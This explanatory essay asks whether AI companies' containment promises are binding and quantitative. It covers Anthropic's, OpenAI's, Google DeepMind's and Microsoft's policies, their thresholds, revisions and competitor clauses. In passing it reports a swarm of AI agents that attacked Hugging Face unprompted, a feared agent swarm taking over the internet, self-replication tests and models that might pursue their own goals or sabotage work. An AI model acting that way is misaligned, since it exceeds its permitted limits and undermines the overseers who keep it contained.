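# Have AI Companies Made Binding, Quantitative Commitments on Containment?

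## What counts as a binding, quantitative commitment on containment

In writing about advanced AI, containment means the measures that keep a powerful AI system, its weights and its effects within limits its developer has set. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and may be able to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers say they will keep such systems under control, and most have published policies describing how. It is hard to tell whether these amount to commitments, because a developer can sincerely promise to control AI without obliging anyone to do anything specific.

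Developers can use roughly five kinds of containment measure. The first is securing the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests precautions against theft that include central control of third-party applications and software updates. The second is isolating the system. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of an AI able to copy itself and gather resources, which a developer might confine to "extremely secure settings". The third is restricting release. The Korean company Naver proposes to open some risky systems only to authorised users. The fourth is recall, the withdrawal or shutdown of a system already in use. OpenAI proposed something close to this in April 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had urged the US government to develop "coordinated playbooks to contain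 dangerous AI systems" after their release. The fifth is limiting the use of a system to build its successors. METR suggested that a company whose model could automate AI research might have to pause indefinitely.

Searching company documents for the word "containment" would miss the relevant policies. Anthropic's policy never uses the noun; its closest phrase is "catastrophic risk is contained", in an appendix about competitors. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses headings such as "Safety mitigations" and "Security risk management". The search would find Microsoft AI's essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which describes "provable, robust containment and alignment" as the urgent challenge of the century but attaches no figure to it.

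### Three tests

A statement counts as a binding, quantitative commitment on containment if it is about containment, a measured value determines when the company must act or what it must do, and someone outside the company can hold the company to it. A statement can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two, as some invented promises show.

| Invented promise | About containment? | Does a measured value decide? | Can an outsider enforce it? |
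| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We will always keep our strongest models under control." (a chief executive, on a podcast) | Yes | No | No |
| "If more than 2% of sampled answers contain an error, we will retrain the model." (a company blog) | No | Yes | No |
| "We will not sell your conversations to advertisers." (a signed contract with a customer) | No | No | Yes |
| "A model that completes 10 of our 50 test attacks on networks stays on isolated machines." (a company blog) | Yes | Yes | No |
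| The same rule on test attacks, as a condition of a licence, with an outside examiner running the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The blog post about test attacks names a test, a score and a consequence, but the company wrote the test, runs it, reads the score and owns the blog, and it could change any of them at any time. Real policies have the same weakness. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. To enforce a commitment, an outsider needs both power over the company and access to the measurement.

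A commitment is "binding" here if a law, a contract, a court or an independent body makes it hard or impossible for the company to drop it at will. Fear of public embarrassment can also discourage a company from dropping a promise, and Anthropic uses this deliberately. It describes the targets in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" but goals on which it will grade itself in public. That may well change how a company behaves, but the company can still choose to accept the embarrassment.

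### Numbers that decide and numbers that do not

Company policies contain plenty of numbers, and many of them trigger nothing. It matters what a threshold measures.

A capability threshold describes an ability that, once a model reaches it, calls for stronger safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identified slight variations on one such threshold in the biosafety policies of six large developers: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Anthropic's wording at the time contained two figures. It compared what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, and it gave them up to a year. Neither figure determines whether a model has crossed the threshold, because that depends on how much help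 counts as "significant", which the Forum acknowledges developers must judge for themselves.

A capability threshold can include a number that determines when a company's policy calls for action. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that Magic, an AI start-up, set quantitative thresholds on capability benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). If a model crosses them, Magic's policy calls for further evaluations and safeguards, or a halt to development.

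A risk threshold limits harm itself, by its likelihood or its size. An example would be a rule that a model may add no more than ten expected deaths a year. The Forum calls this the direct way to measure risk and also the hardest to apply reliably, since nobody can estimate the harm from future models with much confidence. Aviation and nuclear power manage risk this way, but Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Anterola and colleagues try to supply figures for cyberattacks by modeling expected harm.

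Some thresholds refer to risk but give no figure. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, in the version that Anterola and colleagues quote, depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". The Forum would class this as an outcome-based threshold, which is set by starting from a harmful scenario and assessing how much the model helps bring it about. OpenAI's nearest equivalent depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

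A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. This measure is appealing because it is easy to calculate, but it is a poor guide to danger because a larger training run does not always produce a riskier model.

Some figures only define terms. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition sets how bad a harm must be to count as severe, but doesn't limit how likely OpenAI may make it. Statutes also contain such figures, as in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

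Procedural numbers govern a company's process without limiting risk. Anthropic undertakes to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it could meet every deadline while the reported risks kept rising. A case from August 2026 is harder to classify. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a process that its monitoring has flagged if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Here a measured value does trigger an act of containment, but it limits how long staff may deliberate, not how capable or dangerous a model may be. The figure is therefore still procedural, though more useful than most.

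### From interview remark to legal duty

Force comes in degrees, and the form of a statement is a fair first guide to how much of it there is.

The interview remark has the fewest features of a binding, quantitative commitment. In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, head of consumer AI at Microsoft, told a Bloomberg programme that the company would stop developing any system that "has the potential to run away from us". Bloomberg Law used the word "pledges" in its headline, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). Suleyman did not specify a test for whether a system has that potential or say who would apply it.

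A policy proposal to government is a more considered document, but it can bind anyone only if the government later acts on it. On its page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI described the April paper as a "slate of people-first policy ideas". A company can ask the state to prepare for dangerous systems at large without promising anything about its own systems.

A published company policy ranks higher because the company is describing its own conduct in writing, and readcan compare what it does with what it wrote. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four more times by July 8, publishing a note on the changes each time. These revisions are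 public, and they also show how easily the company can change the policy.

A promise to a government is made to a body with power, but breaking it does not necessarily bring a penalty. Only a legal duty, the most binding kind of commitment, lets a court or regulator impose one. These kinds of commitment are connected. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A law can also make a company's own policy legally binding by requiring the company to follow it.

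A commitment's precision does not depend on how binding it is. For example, a statute may contain no threshold, while an executive may give an exact figure on a podcast.

### If-then commitments

Most of the companies' policies share a design that Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it, described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Once a model can do X, which Karnofsky calls the tripwire, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are.

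The primer considers a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy this model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

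The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same without the model, and see who succeeded in making the weapon. That experiment is too dangerous to run. Researchers can instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen or, far more cheaply, test the model on biology and chemistry questions. A model that does badly on the questions is probably nowhere near the tripwire, but one that does well might be close, so a careful developer leaves a buffer and applies the safeguards early.

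"Substantial chance", "reliably fail" and "highly unlikely" could each be replaced with a figure, but none of them has been, and a company can adopt the whole structure without specifying any numbers. The if-then form makes a promise conditional, but not quantitative or binding; Karnofsky notes that companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily and that regulators could enforce them.

The idea predates the primer. In a talk published as *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director says the original request to companies dates from early 2023, with METR drafting and Paul Christiano among the advisers. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its account that September. It asked developers to state five things: which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections they need, how they will test, what they will do if capabilities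 get ahead of protections (including whether they are prepared to pause), and how others can check. Anthropic issued its first policy the same month and promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.

METR also included an exception under which a developer might, in some scenarios, continue scaling if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The idea that one company's restraint might depend on its competitors was therefore present from the start.

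Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. But the design has proved hard to operate. In explaining its February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that the capability levels it had set in advance turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high.

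### The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Governments took up the design at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common text. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presents the agreement as a world first. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

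In AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit to setting thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". They also commit to explaining how they chose the thresholds and monitoring how close their models come to them. "In the extreme", they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

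That is plainly a promise about containment, but it fails the second test because the text sets no threshold. Each company chooses its own, which it may express in terms of capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore keep the promise easily by setting a very high threshold. The companies agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, which is difficult if the threshold is vague, but they did not say that an outsider must make the assessment.

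On the third test, the text describes the commitments as voluntary, allows each company's approach to "evolve", and calls only for a public explanation when that happens. It names no penalty. Outsiders could easily check one promise, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from about a month after that summit, lists twelve published frameworks, including a draft from xAI, and six signatories with none: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

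People who know this record well disagree about whether it amounts to a real commitment. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the Seoul text would ensure transparency and accountability, and on that view the companies have committed themselves in a way that matters. The opposing view is that a promise its author can rewrite does not bind. METR took a version of this view in 2023. It recommended such policies but wrote that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and were no substitute for regulation. There is a separate disagreement about numbers. Anterola and colleagues want common quantitative floors that outsiders can audit, while Anthropic now prefers that developers make a strong argument for safety, because it does not think anyone can yet specify in much detail which tests should settle the question.

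## The case that companies have committed themselves: public statements and policy papers

AI executives present some of their public statements as commitments. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) than build it in a way that cost humanity control over its own future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable models.

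The case for taking such statements seriously is that people act on them. Researchers choose an employer partly by what its leaders say about safety, and they can leave or talk to reporters if the leaders go back on it. Customers matter too. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argued that a technical lead will be worth little if people and governments do not trust the technology enough to adopt it. And a company that has asked legislators for mandatory safety rules will look foolish lobbying against them a year later. So a public promise gives several groups a reason to be angry if the company breaks it, and losing the support of some of them would hurt the company.

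However, people can punish a broken promise only if they can tell it was broken. It is much easier to tell whether a company has published a document by a promised date than whether it has been careful.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest account of how one company's conduct might move a whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that if careful developers refuse to build powerful AI, humanity loses the benefits or authoritarian states get the technology first, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's answer is to build carefully and succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. Amodei calls this a race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts corners because the others do.

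The argument has several steps and could fail at any of them. A developer adopts a costly precaution and announces it. Customers and recruits reward the developer, or at least do not desert it, and rivals learn that the precaution is affordable. The rivals then adopt something similar to avoid looking worse. Legislators now have a working example and can require the remaining developers to follow it.

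The history of company safety policies fits this fairly well, since rivals soon followed Anthropic's example and legislators later built on the results. But METR had already been asking companies for such policies, so the rivals might have published theirs anyway. They also mainly adopted the form of Anthropic's policy, and a company can do that while setting weaker conditions.

By September 2026 Amodei thought that competing on safety was no longer enough and that developers also had to improve their models more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build its own successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet and do hundreds of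 billions of dollars of damage.

Some customers will pay extra for a model they can trust, but hardly any will do so for one delayed by a slowdown. Anthropic undertakes only the first of the plan's three steps alone. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, requires companies in democratic countries to act together, with government help where the law prevents this. The third requires democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

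Believable public statements might still help, because they raise a lab's confidence that its rivals will slow down. Suppose that, compared with racing ahead, a lab gains *b* by slowing down if its rivals do too, and loses *c* by slowing down alone. If it thinks its rivals will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is the better choice when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *c* is three times *b*, the lab must be more than 75% confident that its rivals will slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, may have raised that confidence in September 2026 when he wrote that he expected labs to slow development voluntarily, as Insurance Journal reported in *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

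But a lab that intends to race also has reason to make the same statement, so rivals should discount it unless they can check. Amodei therefore calls outside evaluation the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. If a lab would rather race while its rivals hold back, *b* is negative, and only enforcement will make it slow down, however confident it is that the others will.

### OpenAI's papers

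OpenAI has published the most, and its wording has become firmer over time. *AI progress and recommendations* (November 6, 2025) centers on the statement that "no one should deploy" superintelligence before developers have robust ways to align and control it. This statement covers OpenAI only because it covers everyone. It restricts deployment, so a developer could train such a system and use it internally without violating it. OpenAI also did not say who would decide whether a system is superintelligent and whether control of it is robust, or how they would decide.

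The November text is even more tentative about shared standards. OpenAI "can imagine" that an agreement among labs on "AI control evaluations", which test whether a developer can keep a model in check, would be "quite helpful". The company also says that the cost of a given level of machine intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year and that current systems seem 80% of the way to an AI researcher, but none of the post's figures sets a limit. OpenAI compares the standards it has in mind to building codes and fire standards. The comparison is a good one because a building code gives measurements, and an inspector can close a building that fails them.

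The April 2026 paper on industrial policy proposes "model containment playbooks", which OpenAI's newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, summarises as "coordinated response plans to limit harm from dangerous or uncontrolled AI systems". The summary does not specify who would draw up the plans, but SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI wants the US government to do it. The paper also proposes developing auditing standards and preparing for a future in which a few highly capable models need audits before and after deployment. Another proposal is to encourage AI companies to adopt forms of governance that serve the public interest.

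One idea in the same list does have a trigger. OpenAI proposes automatic support for workers, such as cash and wage insurance, that would expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds". So the company's policy staff knew how to write a conditional rule with a measurable trigger for public spending, but they did not propose one for dangerous models.

In April, OpenAI also set figures for itself, but for research funding. It offered grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credit for using its models, and anyone can follow whether it awards them. By June 9, it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing possible recipients.

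That June OpenAI also issued its *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal legislation. As Lehane summarises it, Congress would establish common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, rules for reporting incidents and better national preparedness. It would also create shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The plan is only a request unless Congress enacts it, but it would then bind OpenAI far more tightly than anything the company has promised on its own. The proposal for shared measures is the most relevant to containment, because a numerical limit on self-improvement requires an agreed way to measure it.

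Lehane's own essay, from September 9, comes much closer to a commitment. Lehane writes that OpenAI "will slow or stop" the development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". Lehane adds that OpenAI has done this before and that its Preparedness Framework requires it. The trigger remains open, however, because OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are sufficient. Lehane also writes that OpenAI has already required an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend, before wider use of its Astra model inside the company, but does not give the pass mark.

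In late November, OpenAI's leaders began to discuss measurable limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki proposed limits with perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity is a standard score for how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in 20 would score 20, and a better model would score lower. A limit might therefore forbid anyone to train a model that scores below an agreed figure on an agreed body of text. An outsider with access to the model could check its score, but nobody can check compliance with a term like "unacceptable" in the same way. However, perplexity tracks general ability, and two models with the same score could differ a good deal in how dangerous they are.

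In a post a week later, Altman and Brockman said they want labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. OpenAI's own part in this proposed agreement depends on the other companies joining.

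### Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman

The clearest promise in any of these texts is the first step of Amodei's plan. Anthropic commits, "unilaterally" and "now", to let a team of outside evaluators, from a body such as METR, work inside the company with lasting access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators are to check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

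The promise includes no numbers, such as how many evaluators there will be or how long they will stay. An outsider could still recognise a failure by checking whether the evaluators are in the building. The promise is weak as a containment measure because the evaluators observe and report, and Amodei does not give them the power to halt a training run.

The pacing itself is much vaguer. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and Amodei's "extra year or two" is an estimate of how much delay would be useful, not a promise to take it. Anthropic has since announced a fixed waiting period before new models may help build more capable ones. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei also wanted a federal agency, modelled on the one that regulates aviation, with power to block a model's release from its first day.

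Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body in his July 14, 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The body would set benchmarks, and any developer whose model exceeded certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier lab. Frontier labs would at first share models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

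The thirty-day limit barely constrains the labs, though it is the most quotable number in these texts. Because the limit is "up to" thirty days, a lab could comply by handing over its model the evening before launch. It is also procedural, since it governs only when testers see a model. The benchmark thresholds would matter more, but the body would set those later, and they determine which models it tests. The strongest containment measure in the plan is a slowdown that the body could coordinate among the labs "if deemed necessary", but Hassabis does not say what would make it necessary.

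He also does not promise that Google DeepMind will hand over its models if the body is never created. He told Axios that he hoped to see it working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Rivals welcomed the plan. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters and reported that Altman had called it thoughtful. Their support may be useful to legislators because it shows that the labs would probably accept some such body, but it requires nothing of the supporters until the body exists.

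Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, has made containment central to his public statements. Microsoft announced his superintelligence team within days of OpenAI's November 2025 post, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. In his essay on humanist superintelligence for Microsoft AI, he wrote that people will have to contain and align such systems "constantly, in perpetuity". He assigned the task to "all of humanity", including every lab, start-up and government. Everyone may have to take part, but nobody can enforce a commitment that is assigned to all of humanity.

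Suleyman also distinguishes between two ideas that other executives conflate: containment, which limits what a system can do, and alignment, which makes it care about not doing harm. "Containment has to come first", he wrote in an X post quoted in the article *Microsoft AI CEO*, because alignment without it "is the equivalent of asking nicely". He did not give a test for when containment is good enough for the next stage to begin.

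In December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg that his own company, Microsoft, would stop developing a system that might run away from its makers. His wording was more general on November 30, 2026, when he was asked how technology companies should keep AI aligned with human well-being. He said that "if we can't align it we should not build it" and that "we should stop entirely", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). "We" here seems to mean AI companies in general, and "should" has replaced "would". The condition also changed from containment to alignment, which by his own account is the less secure of the two. It would be unfair to read too much into a few spoken sentences, which is part of the problem with making commitments in interviews. Suleyman had been more practical in September, when he said that coordination would mean telling third parties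 how capable each company's models are, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*.

| Statement | Who is to act | Verb | Trigger | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Everyone | should not deploy | Superintelligence without robust control | None |
| Suleyman to Bloomberg, December 2025 | Microsoft | would stop | A system that might run away | None |
| OpenAI's playbooks, April 2026 | US government | should develop | A dangerous system already released | None |
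| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Congress | should require | Capability at the frontier | None in Lehane's summary |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | US government, then labs | could set up; would share | Release of a frontier model | Up to 30 days |
| Lehane, September 2026 | OpenAI | will slow or stop | "Unacceptable" risk | None |
| Amodei, step one, September 2026 | Anthropic | commits | None; starts at once | None |
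| Amodei, steps two and three | Companies and governments | would coordinate | Not specified | None |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Frontier labs | should agree | Each step up in capability | None reported |
| Suleyman to Axios, November 2026 | AI companies | should stop | A model they cannot align | None |

In three of the ten rows, the speaker's own company has to do something. In most of the others, the speaker asks a government or the whole industry to act, and could ignore the proposal without breaking a promise. These can still be good proposals, because only a state can create a regulator, and a good law would achieve more than any company's promise.

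### A containment playbook with numbers

OpenAI's playbook proposal is short enough to rewrite. In the original, the government should develop coordinated playbooks for containing dangerous AI systems after their release. A quantitative commitment on the same subject might read:

> If a released OpenAI model completes 3 or more of 20 attacks on a standard test network, in a trial that an independent examiner runs, OpenAI will cut off all public access to it within 6 hours. OpenAI will restore access only after the same examiner finds that the model, with new safeguards, completes none. For every hour past the deadline, OpenAI will pay $1 million to a fund for victims of cyberattacks, under a contract that the fund can enforce.

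The figures are invented, and a specialist might choose others. Turning the original into a binding, quantitative promise required adding an examiner, a deadline, a condition for restoring access and a penalty. It also required replacing "dangerous" with a score on a particular test and "contain" with an action that OpenAI can carry out, and moving the duty from the government to the company. The first two sentences of the rewritten version would make the promise quantitative, and the third would make it binding.

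OpenAI could fairly object that this rule covers only the easy case, a model that runs on the company's own computers and that it can switch off. If thieves have copied the weights, or a developer has published them, switching off the company's own model does not stop the copies, and no single company can promise to get them back. Containment would then depend on cloud providers, the police and foreign governments. That is a good reason to ask the state for a plan, but a much weaker reason for OpenAI to leave out the part it could do alone.

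### Whether the statements are only marketing

Critics received the April paper coolly. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, noted that it appeared as OpenAI faced stiffer competition, an upcoming stock-market listing and difficulty living up to its own hype. Fortune (2026) reported that many readers were asking how far to trust the company's words and motives. Another critique, in Tech Policy Press, compared the paper with the companies' conduct and questioned whether the containment playbooks were genuine proposals. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft had spent millions on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, and Altman had threatened to leave the European Union if OpenAI could not comply with its AI Act.

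Anthropic and OpenAI can both cite evidence that their statements are more than public relations. Amodei writes that Anthropic has kept warning about AI's risks and advocating regulation even when this brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit oneself). A firm that cared only about its image would have chosen an easier message. Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators also suggests that it means what it says. OpenAI has supported laws that would bind it. Lehane lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and announces support for four more California bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse. One of the four would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.

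Of these replies, the evaluators are the best evidence, because they can embarrass the company that let them in. The four endorsements are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI gave them after the bills had passed the legislature. Most of the work of passing them was done by then, though the governor could still veto them. A company that issues unwelcome warnings may still gain something by telling investors and customers that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, and Amodei's reply does not rule that out.

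A statement can also be marketing and still bind the company that makes it, which weakens the objection. A shop offers refunds within 30 days to attract customers, but they can hold it to the offer, whether or not the shopkeeper is sincere, because it names a period, a sum and a person entitled to claim. The same goes for AI companies, and OpenAI has more or less accepted this. Lehane writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks, and that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

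## The case that published promises do not bind

An AI company writes its own safety policy, interprets it, runs the tests and can amend the policy afterwards. Critics conclude that the policy does not bind the company at all, because the company can use any of these powers to escape it once compliance becomes too burdensome.

The argument works even if everyone at the company is honest. Suppose the executives believe a new model is safe, but a rule their colleagues wrote two years ago requires them to stop training it. They will probably decide that the rule is out of date, and they may be right. But they would decide the same if they were wrong, so the rule gives outsiders little protection when they need it.

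Anthropic and OpenAI both keep these powers largely in-house. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether the company's assessment of a risk is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee.

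### Anthropic's revisions

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was unusually precise. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to have "Containment Measures" (a term it has since dropped) in place before it trained a model at the next level. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

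Anthropic also planned to test a model each time its effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were to trip at a sixth of the level that worried the company. If danger began at 60 units, the tests would trip at 10, and a model just under 10 at one test would face the next before it passed 40, still short of the danger. If a test tripped and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. If a model was already over the line, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. But after stopping, it could also decide that the test had been too cautious, write a new one into the policy and resume training.

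A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance. It had finished its latest tests three days after a separate three-month deadline, a trivial delay that outsiders know about only because the company disclosed it. In one area, it had also not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not estimate one confidently. In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic extended the deadline to six months, removed the sixfold margin, and decided that success at the self-replication tasks would lead to more testing instead of automatic safeguards. The short deadline had produced rushed tests, and Anthropic no longer thought that this level of self-replication called for ASL-3. These were sensible reasons, but the company had still extended a deadline after missing it.

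Anthropic made two more changes just before the affected rules would have applied. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated employees from stealing the model weights. It put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time that same month. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick the model than to steal it.

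The most awkward sequence came in February 2026. Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the requirement to write the case. It did publish a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which included some of what an affirmative case would have covered.

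Critics would predict this timing, but it would also occur if a company found out what a rule meant only when it tried to follow it. The record does not show which explanation is true, though the difference matters little to someone who was relying on the rule.

Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its policy more quietly. In 2023 it listed them among the misuses it feared, and required experts to try to get help with them from any ASL-3 model before release. It never gave them their own threshold. Versions up to 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", and version 3.0 removed them without explanation. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. If so, that view had changed seven months later, when Amodei was warning that a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds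 of billions of dollars of damage, the figure Anthropic had used to define a catastrophe in 2023 and had also removed in version 3.0.

In May 2025, Anthropic still described the whole policy as a public commitment on what it would train and deploy, but nine months later it used very different wording.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | "we commit to pause the scaling" (2023) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
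| The policy as a whole | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards (2025) | "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" |
| Rivals | Danger from their models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one (2023) | A leader's delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Cyber operations | Under "active assessment" (2025) | No mention |

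In the first row, "them" refers to the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low. These include protecting the weights against theft by well-resourced states, which Anthropic had earlier presented as its own obligation. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever others do.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause makes a company's safeguard depend on what other AI developers do. The reasoning is that if attackers can already get the same help from a careless rival's model, one company's strict safeguards will inconvenience its customers without protecting many people.

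In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer releases or develops a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove it.

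If only the last condition applied, OpenAI could go down to 41%. The first condition should prevent such a large drop, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival behaves worse, because OpenAI's model then adds less to what attackers can already do. The clause also covers the Critical level, OpenAI's name for capabilities that create new kinds of threat.

Two companies with this clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. The public acknowledgement also gives outsiders something to check. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition on overall risk, and it can take rivals into account without invoking the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient.

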